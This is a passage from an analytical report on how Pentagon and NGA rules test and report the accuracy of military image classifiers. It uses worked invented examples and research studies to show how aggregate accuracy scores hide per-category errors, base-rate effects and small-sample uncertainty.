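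With more than two categories, testers can average results in two ways. A micro-average pools all the cases first, while a macro-average calculates a figure for each category and gives every category equal weight. In an invented test, a model labels 882 of 900 civilian cars correctly, 72 of 80 military trucks and 4 of 20 ambulances. Micro-averaged recall is 95.8 per cent, which is the same as aggregate accuracy when every vehicle has exactly one label. Macro-averaged recall is 69.3 per cent. The lower figure suggests a problem, but only the separate category figures show that the model misses four in five ambulances. The guidebook explains both averages but contains no instruction to report the category results behind them.

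Its advice on data comes closer to doing so. It advises testers to look for categories with too few or too many examples. Too many can lead to "giraffing", in which a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes detects giraffes that are not there. It also advises them to check that the labels include every category that matters to the mission. If "ambulance" is not among the labels, the model can only classify an ambulance as something else, and nobody can calculate an error rate for a category that the test data do not record.

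### Testing the reviewer along with the software

A classifier's score describes the label before any human review, but the Department of Defense's manual also requires tests of people and software working together. Operational testers must evaluate how easy the interface is to use, whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent a bad outcome. Testers must also consider response time and workload.

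A test that mixes deliberately wrong labels among correct ones would fit that description well. It could measure what share of the errors reviewers catch at 72 seconds per label, or at four seconds. However, the manual doesn't prescribe such a test or set a minimum catch rate or review time. In practice, testers may learn more about how reviewers feel than about what they miss. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, explains in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that surveys are often the only way to assess workload, fatigue and frustration. These surveys don't measure how many wrong labels reviewers accept.

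The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that when a person approves the machine's recommendations, testers should check that the interface allows an informed decision and repeat their measurements under different levels of stress, workload and fatigue. The guidebook also describes a safety analysis that experts carried out on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety checks. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, and found that some of the procedures for handing control between person and machine were ambiguous.

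But this second guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", such as a screen that proposes targets to an analyst. Its advice on testing a person's approval therefore formally applies only to autonomous systems, though testers could still use it for decision aids. For tests of the model alone, the guidebook refers readers to the AI guidebook.

### Performance after fielding

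A model that passes its tests in summer may perform worse by winter, when it faces snow, fresh camouflage or unfamiliar trucks. Testers call this decline drift. The manual requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of changes in the data, and the ability to return to an earlier version if problems appear. Programme managers must also set criteria for when to retest a fielded system.

The usual method, according to the AI guidebook, is to compare recent images with those used to develop the model. This may require the system to store inputs and outputs that no single mission needs, so engineers have to plan for it early. The comparison can show that the images have changed, but to find out whether the labels are now wrong, someone has to establish what the objects really were. Analysts do this every day when they reject labels, and if the software recorded those rejections, they could be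 used to calculate running error rates by category. The manual requires testers to document unexpected outcomes in the field but doesn't mention rejected labels.

### NGA's accreditation of image models

Pentagon policy also requires accreditation of models, a formal decision that a model is fit for a specific use. When the AI guidebook appeared, the armed services had published no procedure for accrediting machine-learning models. NGA had already started its own scheme for models that analyse imagery, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that Whitworth announced the pilot in August 2024 and gave positive identification as the reason, since a wrong identification might force the country into "some sort of an apology". The pilot was also meant to cover generative AI, which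 the Pentagon's manual leaves out.

Accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of a programme's model development and test procedures, according to NGA (2024), so it mainly assesses how a team builds and tests its models. NGA mentions neither a minimum score nor results by category in its announcements. A sound process makes a good model more likely, but a commander who knows only that a model is accredited doesn't know how often it makes a particular error, such as mistaking a bus for a troop carrier.

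Whitworth (2025) said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that by May 2025 the agency had set criteria for its own model card and accredited two models, one of which Maven uses. Whitworth called telling combatants from non-combatants the most vital thing in targeting, then said the best way to judge a year's progress was "to measure how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the model produces labels. Maven's delay had fallen by 80 per cent in a year, and the agency was receiving millions of detections a day, but Whitworth gave no error rate. If 1 per cent of a million daily detections were false, analysts would face 10,000 false detections a day.

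In 2026 NGA invited companies to put their computer vision models through a 90-day accreditation process that could help them win contracts, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Whitworth described another NGA project that lets troops train a new model in the field within hours or days, far less time than accreditation takes. It is unclear whether such models need accreditation before anyone relies on them.

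### The test office and what it publishes on Maven

DOT&E approves test plans for major systems and reports to Congress on how they perform. It was overseeing 173 systems at the end of September 2025. Its annual report for fiscal year 2025 has chapters on trucks, radars and accounting software, but none on Maven.

The inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA jointly set out to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven, according to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024). The final report and its single recommendation are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the recommendation concerns accuracy. The public page for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* lists it as still open. (The administration now calls the Pentagon the Department of War.)

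DOT&E also has fewer people to do this work. On 28 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to justify the cuts and the classification of test reports that the office used to release.

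The order's effect on testing is hard to judge from the office's output. The office approved 87 test plans in fiscal 2025, up from the 65 reported for the year before in DOT&E's *Executive Summary*, while its published reports fell from 47 to 43. But the fiscal year ended only four months after the order, and the number of approvals is weak evidence of how closely anyone read the plans.

Even before the cuts, testing often fell short of what the rules require. DOT&E assessed the testing of 26 systems in fiscal 2025 and judged it adequate for 16, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4, which was similar to the previous nine years. Some of the testing fell short because units received systems before any operational test, or because the version tested differed from the one fielded. These figures cover weapons and software of every kind, so they don't show how well the Pentagon tests classifiers.

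### Changes in 2026

In July 2026, the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still showed Manual 5000.101 with its original date and no amendments. The department had added *DoW Manual 5000.103 Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) to the same series in February, but that manual covers cyber testing.

The test office plans to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals, and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between tests by contractors, developers and operational testers. Sharing data would spare programmes from repeating the same trials, but it poses a particular risk for classifiers because the independent test set is only useful while developers cannot see it.

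On 15 January 2026, the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS, the previous process for setting requirements, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. Since the manual leaves minimum scores to each system's requirements, the new process could affect how accurate a classifier has to be even though the manual hasn't changed.

### What an accuracy report should state

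A useful entry in an accuracy report might read: "Version 4 mislabelled 16 of 20 ambulances in daylight drone video in March 2026, at a threshold of 0.7." It would also give an interval, the range of true error rates that fits the result. For 16 errors in 20 cases, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. The model clearly mislabels ambulances often, but the test was too small to measure the error rate precisely.

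An enemy could use such entries to disguise launchers as whatever the model overlooks, which is a fair reason to keep them from the public but not from the commanders and reviewers who act on the labels. Neither the manual nor the AI guidebook requires the whole entry, and NGA's announcements omit most of it.

| A useful report would state | Manual 5000.101 (binding) | AI guidebook (advice) | NGA accreditation (as announced) |
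|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test cases in each category | Not required | Check for missing and under-represented categories | Not mentioned |
| Error rate for each category, with an interval | Not required; asks for metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall | Not requested; explains how to average across categories | Not mentioned |
| Operating conditions of the test | Required | Advised, with average and worst case separate | Reviews test procedures; no conditions named |
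| Decision threshold | Not required | Explains the trade-off; does not ask for the setting | Not mentioned |
| Date of the test and version of the model | Version history required; no rule on dating each score | Keep a history of performance and watch for drift | Not mentioned |

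## What an average score leaves out

A commander whose accuracy report omits the category results has only aggregate accuracy to go on, and that figure is a weighted average.

### Weights from the test set

If w is a category's share of the test set and a is the classifier's accuracy within that category, then

aggregate accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

with the shares adding up to 1. In an invented test, a classifier labels 9,000 military vehicles, 900 civilian trucks and 100 ambulances. It is right about 97 per cent of the military vehicles, 85 per cent of the trucks and 40 per cent of the ambulances, so its aggregate accuracy is

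(0.90 × 97) + (0.09 × 85) + (0.01 × 40) = 95.35 per cent.

The classifier misclassifies 60 of the 100 ambulances, but ambulances make up only one per cent of the test, so they can move the average by at most one point. The average would be 94.95 per cent if it misclassified every ambulance and 95.95 per cent if it misclassified none. An update that raised accuracy on military vehicles from 97 to 98 per cent but misclassified every ambulance would still raise the average from 95.35 to 95.85 per cent.

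*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) notes that pooling suits settings where errors are equally serious in every category, but can hide a drop in accuracy in a small category as long as the large one stays accurate. The macro-average here would be 74 per cent, which is a better warning, but its equal weights are also arbitrary because most roads carry fewer ambulances than trucks.

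### The same classifier in a town

Now a unit uses this classifier in a town with 500 military vehicles, 9,000 civilian trucks and 500 ambulances. Assume that accuracy within each category stays the same, and that whenever the classifier misclassifies a civilian vehicle, it labels the vehicle military.

| | Accuracy | Vehicles in the town | Labelled correctly | Flagged as military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
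| **Military vehicles** | 97% | 500 | 485 | 485 |
| **Civilian trucks** | 85% | 9,000 | 7,650 | 1,350 |
| **Ambulances** | 40% | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| **All vehicles** | 83.35% | 10,000 | 8,335 | 2,135 |

Aggregate accuracy falls to about 83 per cent, and precision falls much further, from 98 per cent to about 23. In the test, 8,730 of the 8,925 flagged vehicles were military. In the town, only 485 of 2,135 are, so more than three flags in four are on civilian vehicles. The classifier's accuracy within each category is unchanged, but the base rate, the share of real targets among everything it classifies, has dropped from 90 per cent to 5.

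The general formula is

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of civilian vehicles that the classifier flags. In the town, b is 0.05, r is 0.97 and f is about 0.17. False flags swamp the true ones because there are 19 civilian vehicles for every military one. For nine flags in ten to be right at the same recall, the classifier could flag only about 54 of the town's 9,500 civilian vehicles, instead of 1,650.

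People often overlook base rates. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) uses a well-known puzzle about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there is one real case and about 50 false alarms, so someone who tests positive has only about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. People make this mistake less often when they work in whole numbers, which is a good reason to report "485 of 2,135 flags" alongside any percentage. Lawyers and judges can overlook base rates too. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that even extremely accurate mass screening produces many false positives, and that the EU's Court of Justice failed to address this when it ruled on the screening of air passengers' data.

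The base rate also affects how much human review achieves. Suppose reviewers accept every correct flag and reject nine in ten of the false ones. In the test, about 20 civilian vehicles would remain among some 8,750 approved targets. In the town, the same review would leave 165 among 650, or one in four. A force that cut its review in the town because of the 95.35 per cent score would be doing so where reviewers have far more false flags to catch than in the test.

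### When the vehicles look different too

The town calculation assumes that ambulances there look much like the ambulances in the test. Statisticians use the term label shift when the mix of categories changes but the appearance of each one stays the same. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider this a fair assumption in many medical settings, where a disease has the same symptoms everywhere but is more common in some places. When it holds, a commander with the category accuracies and a rough idea of local traffic can work out the new precision without another test. The average alone is not enough for this, because many different sets of category accuracies average to 95.35 per cent.

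A new place usually also changes how the images look, because the backgrounds, dust, light and sensor angles differ, and this changes the accuracy for each category. Classifiers have scored near 99 per cent for years on MSTAR, a set of radar images of vehicles released by American military research agencies in the 1990s. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent when the researchers swapped the backgrounds in the test images, and reproduces the effect with a modern network. Accuracy fell because the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the ground around the vehicle.

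Decision thresholds don't transfer well to new locations either. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested software that finds missing people in drone images. They set a standard detector's threshold at one location to give a chosen number of false alarms per image. At new locations, the same threshold gave 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. If the false alarm rate doubled in the invented town, precision would fall from 23 per cent to 13 per cent.

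Prati and de Faria suggest a way to tell the two kinds of change apart. If precision falls while accuracy within each category holds steady, the mix of categories has changed. If accuracy within a category falls, the classifier is getting worse at that category. Both checks require knowing what the vehicles really were, which testers in a war may learn late or never.

### How little a small category proves

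The classifier identified 40 of 100 ambulances correctly. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy on ambulances is about 31 to 50 per cent. For aggregate accuracy, measured on 10,000 cases, the same method gives an interval of 94.9 to 95.7 per cent. The published aggregate figure can therefore look very precise even though the classifier's accuracy on ambulances, which is what matters to an ambulance crew, is known much less precisely.

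Testing on a hundred ambulances is enough to show that this classifier is bad at recognising them, but would not be enough to show that a better one is safe. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no errors can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/n.

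This is known as the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators require it when a suspected side effect never appears in a trial. The rule applies to subgroups of patients as well as to the whole trial, and it applies to vehicles in the same way. If a system classifies 100 ambulances without an error, its error rate for ambulances could still be as high as 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 300 ambulances, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000, all classified without an error.

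If ambulances are 1 per cent of traffic, testers who sampled at random would have to collect 300,000 vehicles to get 3,000 ambulances. It is better to look for ambulances specifically, but this makes them a larger share of the test set than of traffic, so the average score is even less like the accuracy that users will see.

Estimating an error rate takes many more cases than showing that it is below a given limit. *The P-DESTRE* (2020), which introduced a set of drone footage of pedestrians, uses a rule of thumb that testers need about 100/p cases, where p is the error rate, to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at most a fifth above the measured one. For an error rate of 1 per cent, that means about 10,000 cases in the category.

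The choice of formula matters for small samples. The textbook confidence interval has zero width when a classifier makes no errors, so correctly identifying 20 out of 20 ambulances would seem to prove that it never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a study of language model tests, recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 84 to 100 per cent.

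A finding of "no significant difference" between categories may mean very little. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing medical risk models, points out that such a result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditors looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small to show one. The printed result looks the same in each case. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which discusses simulated survey respondents, similarly argues that a subgroup of 30 people cannot support a strong claim in either direction.

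### Near-duplicate images

All these sample sizes assume independent cases, and frames from the same video are not independent. A drone that circles a parked ambulance for a minute, filming 30 frames a second, records 1,800 images, but they amount to little more than one test because they all show the same ambulance in the same light.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as 1 + ρ(m − 1). Here m is the number of images in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If testers have 3,000 ambulance images, 100 from each of 30 videos, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5 and the effective sample size is about 59. A test without errors would then put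 an upper limit of roughly 5 per cent on the error rate, compared with 0.1 per cent for 3,000 independent images. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size is only 30, one for each video.

The correction can be large in real tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions in a reading test tripled the standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty, which is equivalent to having only about one-ninth as many questions. Face recognition tests have a similar problem because each person appears in many comparisons. According to *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), the effective number of comparisons can be as low as about half the number of people, however many pairs the testers compare.

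When near-duplicate images appear in both the training and test data, the score is too high because the classifier is tested on images almost identical to those it trained on. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes this risk in VisDrone, a widely used set of drone videos. Consecutive frames often show the same street from nearly the same angle, and a random split can put one frame in the training data and the next in the test data.

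Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured how the split between training and test data affects the scores of software that identifies drones from their radio signals. The public data set had only four recordings of each of the two drone types compared, cut into many short segments. When segments from one recording could appear in both training and test data, the classifier had a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.74. When Shulman held out whole recordings, the score fell to 0.46, no better than guessing. In a simulation where no classifier could be right about more than roughly 65 per cent of new recordings, splitting the segments randomly still produced scores close to 100 per cent.

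Venkat and Anjali found a similar gap in thermal images of people. Their detector found 32.7 per cent of people on the published split and 12.3 per cent when they held out blocks of frames that seemed to come from the same recording. They call the comparison exploratory, partly because they had chosen some settings using frames from the held-out blocks. In the version of a second data set that they downloaded, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images.

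Duplicates don't always matter this much. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that removing near-duplicates from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, barely changed accuracy. Only 269 of the 50,000 validation images matched training images. Military footage is more likely to contain many frames from few flights, as the drone recordings do, so a report should state how many separate flights, places and vehicles each figure is based on.

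### What each error costs

Aggregate accuracy gives the same weight to missing a launcher and flagging an ambulance as a target. Flores and colleagues criticise this equal weighting in medicine, where missing a disease and treating a healthy patient rarely do equal harm. We can see how much it matters for targeting by comparing the classifier from the example with a hypothetical one that is slightly worse at finding military vehicles but much better at recognising civilian ones.

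| | Original classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on military vehicles** | 97% | 94% |
| **Accuracy on civilian trucks** | 85% | 90% |
| **Accuracy on ambulances** | 40% | 95% |
| **Aggregate accuracy in the test** | 95.35% | 93.65% |
| **Aggregate accuracy in the town** | 83.35% | 90.45% |
| **Military vehicles missed in the town** | 15 | 30 |
| **Civilian vehicles flagged in the town** | 1,650 | 925 |

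A buyer who went by the test average would choose the original classifier. In the town, it would find 15 more military vehicles but also flag 725 more civilian ones for reviewers as possible targets. It would be the better choice only if missing one military vehicle were at least 48 times as bad as flagging one civilian vehicle. That is conceivable if the vehicles are rocket launchers aimed at a city and reviewers catch nearly every false flag. It is much harder to defend for an autonomous weapon, because no reviewer checks the flags before it attacks.

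Costs should also affect the decision threshold. If a score is a reliable probability, the rule that minimises expected cost is to flag a vehicle when its probability of being military exceeds

cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss).

If a false flag is 19 times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 0.95.

Commanders have to think in totals, because a system that reduces the number of wrongful attacks saves lives even if it does worse on one category. But the total should be weighted by the number of vehicles of each kind where the force will operate and the harm from each error. Aggregate accuracy uses the test set's mix and counts every error equally. Even a properly weighted total would not be enough to judge a system, because the legal duty to verify applies to each attack. Concentrated errors are also easier to prevent than scattered ones, because a force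 that knows of them can tell which vehicles to check again.

### Categories that nobody labelled

A labelled category can contain unlabelled subcategories. In the example, "civilian truck" might include lorries carrying aid, water tankers and farm vehicles with pipes on the back. The classifier could correctly identify 95 per cent of the ordinary lorries and almost none of the tankers, and the report would still show 85 per cent accuracy for trucks.

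Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients with a drain were already being treated, so the model was worst at finding the patients who most needed treatment. Patients without a drain made up only a fifth of the cases, and nobody had labelled them separately.

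An average score may also not show whether software recognises protected vehicles. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that the red cross, the red crescent and the logos of aid organisations appear to be missing from military training data or treated as background noise, so tests don't check whether software recognises them. This is hard to confirm because military data sets are mostly secret. The article proposes a pass-or-fail test that targeting software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) warns that software for detecting civilians near a target could also overlook people in wheelchairs if its training data included too few of them.

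Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways testers can look for hidden categories. Testers can list and label more subcategories in advance, but this only finds the ones they think of. They can go through the errors by eye, as the radiologist did, but may not notice a rare pattern. They can also have software group similar images and see which groups have high error rates. Simple grouping partly separated X-rays with and without drains, but it did not produce useful groups in another data set. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) found that newer grouping methods can expose gaps in performance between subgroups, though their results are hard to check when nobody knows the true subgroups.

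### Wrong labels in the test data

Testers compare the classifier's answers with labels that people supplied, and some of those labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked, so the errors may matter little to a buyer choosing between models. They matter more to a commander who wants to know whether a classifier's error rate is 1 per cent, because that is smaller than the share of labels that are wrong.

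The worst case is when the people labelling the test data and the classifier make the same mistake. Suppose 50 of the 9,000 "military vehicles" in the example are really ambulances that looked like army trucks from above, and the classifier also labels them military. The test counts all 50 as correct. With the right labels, aggregate accuracy falls only from 95.35 to 94.85 per cent, but accuracy on ambulances falls from 40 per cent to 27, because the classifier identified only 40 of 150 correctly.

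Label quality also differs between categories. In a set of bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, the original labels marked 92 per cent of fractures as abnormal but only 60 per cent of cases of degenerative joint disease. An annotator who labels vehicles using only the image given to the classifier is likely to find the same ones confusing as the classifier does. A second sensor or a report from the ground can help.

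### Confidence scores within a category

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that 90 per cent of the vehicles with a score of 0.9 for "military" are military. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a badly calibrated experimental targeting algorithm that was right about 25 per cent of the time while its confidence was 90 per cent. An official blamed the training data.

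Scores that are right on average but wrong for one kind of vehicle are easier to miss. Suppose 1,000 vehicles get a score of 0.9 and 900 of them are military, which matches the score. Of the 960 with an open cargo bed, 894 (93 per cent) are military. The other 40 are box-shaped vans, and only 6 of those (15 per cent) are military. An analyst who sees 0.9 beside a van should treat it as 0.15, but nothing on the screen would indicate this. Selective deferral, which sends only some cases, usually those with low scores, to full human review, would also miss these vans.

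Such a check has to group cases by features a reviewer can see beforehand, such as body shape, district or time of day. Grouping by true category would not work, because no real ambulance in this example is a military target, whatever its score.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires scores to be right within many overlapping groups at once. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that multicalibration depends on groups chosen in advance and may overlook others. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) suggests leaving out groups of fewer than about ten cases, because their results may be mostly random noise. Failures within groups can be common even when a guarantee holds overall. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited predictions about Alzheimer's disease that came with a range meant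 to contain the true value a stated share of the time. The ranges met that share on average but fell short of it for the highest-risk group in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target level.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. The example's test set has nine military vehicles for every civilian one, so the odds that a vehicle is military are 9 to 1 before anyone looks at its image. A calibrated score of 0.9 also means odds of 9 to 1, so an image with that score adds no evidence. In the town the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same image should score 0.05. A vehicle that scored 0.99 in the test should score about 0.37. Flores and colleagues set out this correction, which multiplies the score's odds by the ratio of the new starting odds to the old ones. It works only if the original scores were calibrated and if military and civilian vehicles each look the same in both places.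 The second condition is only roughly true in the example because ambulances make up a smaller share of the town's civilian vehicles.

### When an average is informative

An average is most useful when the conditions of use match those of the test, error rates are similar across categories, and errors are about equally serious. A model that counts parked lorries at one port, in pictures from one satellite, may come close to meeting these conditions. The port looks much the same from month to month, users want a total, and a mistake about one lorry is as bad as a mistake about another.

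When error rates are similar across categories, the weights matter little. If accuracy is between 94 and 96 per cent in every category, the average will stay in that range for any mix of vehicles, as long as the images don't change. But a buyer should not expect similar error rates, and can only confirm them from the category results. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will generally not perform equally across them, because the data differ. Some vehicles are harder to recognise, so a gap may not be the developer's fault, though the reviewers still need to know about it.

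A reviewer cannot judge how far to trust a flag from accuracy alone, even if accuracy is equal in every category. If a classifier were right about 95 per cent of military vehicles, 95 per cent of civilian trucks and 95 per cent of ambulances, its aggregate accuracy would be 95 per cent whatever the mix of vehicles. In the town, if it again labelled every misread civilian vehicle as military, it would flag 475 military vehicles and 475 civilian ones.

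## Accuracy measured on test sets and in exercises

Published accuracy figures for military classifiers range from about 10 per cent to more than 99 per cent. The highest come from image collections that researchers prepared in advance, and the lowest from models that armed forces used in a new location. The figures often describe different tasks, so a reader needs to know what the software had to do, which images it was tested on, and who counted the errors.

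### Ten vehicles on radar

Researchers have tested classifiers on MSTAR, an American set of radar images, since the 1990s. In the usual test, the software receives an image already cropped around one vehicle and picks one of ten types, including the T-72 tank, the ZIL-131 lorry and the D7 bulldozer. *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) reports a neural network that labelled 2,409 of 2,420 images correctly, or 99.55 per cent.

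The usual arrangement of the data makes such scores easier to reach. Researchers train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees. The data table in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists one serial number for each type, so the test covers only one vehicle of each type. The only T-72, number A64, appears in 299 training images and 274 test images. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising that particular tank from almost the same angle.

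The average also counts all mistakes equally, although in targeting it is more dangerous to label a civilian vehicle as armoured than to confuse two armoured vehicles. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) prints the full confusion matrix of an older method. The method did worst on BRDM-2 scout cars, identifying only 74 per cent of them, but it labelled nearly all the others as some other armoured vehicle, so 99 per cent were still classed as armoured. It identified 89 per cent of the lorries and 91 per cent of the bulldozers, the closest things in the set to civilian vehicles, but labelled every one it got wrong as an armoured vehicle.

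Newer models make fewer mistakes, though not always on the same vehicles. The 2018 network recognised every ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun but misclassified a few BRDM-2s. A model in *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024), which was 97.75 per cent accurate overall, recognised every BRDM-2 but was least accurate on the ZSU-23-4. It labelled 5.32 per cent of these guns as BTR-70 troop carriers, possibly because both have turrets that look round from above. A unit that has learned one model's weak points can't assume that an update with similar average accuracy has the same ones.

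Researchers make MSTAR harder by testing at steeper angles or on vehicle variants with different equipment. Scores usually fall, as they did when researchers swapped the backgrounds.

### Detection probability and false alarms

In the field, the software has to search many square kilometres of uncropped imagery, most of which contains no targets. Engineers describe its performance with two numbers. The probability of detection, which is the same as recall, is the share of real targets that the software finds. The false-alarm rate is the number of false detections per square kilometre, per image or per hour.

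Suppose 20 rocket launchers are hidden in 1,000 square kilometres. At a low decision threshold, a detector finds 90 per cent of them and raises 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre. Analysts receive 18 correct detections and 100 false alarms, so precision is 15 per cent. At a higher threshold, the detector finds 70 per cent and raises 0.01 false alarms per square kilometre, which gives 14 correct detections, 10 false alarms and a precision of 58 per cent. A curve of detection probability against false-alarm rate shows this trade-off across all thresholds, and a maker who quotes only the detection probability gives an incomplete result. The ten-vehicle MSTAR test can't measure false alarms on empty ground because every image contains a vehicle.

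Tests of detectors on ordinary pictures often report mean average precision instead. Testers lower the threshold step by step, average the precision over all levels of recall, and repeat this for each category. A detection usually counts as correct only if the area shared by its box and the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. *Recognition of military equipment using computer vision methods* reports 69.5 and 72.4 per cent on this measure for two models covering 14 categories of vehicle. The share of vehicles a model finds and the share of its boxes that are right both depend on the threshold a user sets, so the higher figure does not mean that either share is 72 per cent.

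### Photographs of military vehicles

One of the highest recent accuracy scores is 98.83 per cent, for a model described in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*. The original paper, *AI-Driven Military Decision Support System Using Deep Learning and Tactical Image Intelligence*, appeared in the Journal of Science Engineering Technology and Management Science. It used 6,197 images for training and 1,550 for testing, so the model made about 18 mistakes on the test set. According to Inkstick, the confusion matrix shows that in nearly all of them the model mixed up assault helicopters and transport helicopters.

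The other three categories were tanks, self-propelled artillery and transport aeroplanes. None of the five was civilian, so a commander cannot tell from the score of 98.83 per cent how often the classifier would wrongly flag buses or other civilian vehicles.

The comparison models' scores suggest that the test was also easy. A decision tree, which sorts images using simple yes-or-no rules and normally classifies photographs poorly, scored 90.12 per cent. Perhaps the aircraft stood out against the sky, or near-identical pictures were in both the training and test data. Inkstick mentions no check for duplicates.

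*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tests versions of CLIP, a kind of model that matches pictures with written descriptions. The researchers, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 vehicle types. Without any training on these vehicles, the models scored between 31 and 88.5 per cent on clear pictures. The researchers then covered part of each picture with grey dots, streaks or bars to imitate snow, rain and obstacles.

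The pattern of the cover affected accuracy as much as the amount did. One model scored 81 per cent on clear pictures. With about 80 per cent of the picture covered, it scored about 59 per cent under vertical bars but about 21 per cent under rain-like streaks. Bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, whereas streaks break up every part of it.

Extra training raised accuracy much less in simulated snow than on clear pictures. With 16 training pictures of each vehicle, another model improved from 55.6 to 88 per cent on clear pictures. Van Woerden and colleagues measure robustness as average accuracy over all levels of cover, divided by accuracy on clear pictures, and for snow this ratio fell from 54 to 36 per cent. Multiplying each ratio by the clear-picture score gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before the training and 32 per cent after it. A buyer who saw only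 the clear-picture scores would expect a gain of 32 points, when the gain in snow was about 2. The researchers simulated snow with grey dots, a crude imitation, and ran each test only once.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a later TNO study, took the model that had scored 81 per cent on clear photographs and tested it on 289 images cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model scored 81 per cent on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third, even though it only had to name broad groups such as military trucks or self-propelled artillery. Alblas and colleagues attribute the differences to video quality. Three videos are too few to predict the score on a fourth, and an average over all of them would have hidden the low score on the second.

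The same researchers also had 1,813 images from 80 videos filmed in France and Norway. The images showed civilian vehicles, camouflage, rain and snow. They would have been a better test for targeting, but the researchers used them to study a method of grouping images by their surroundings and did not report the classifier's accuracy on them. The method could eventually help testers find conditions in which a model fails, though its descriptions of different groups of military images still overlapped.

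### Published scores for Maven

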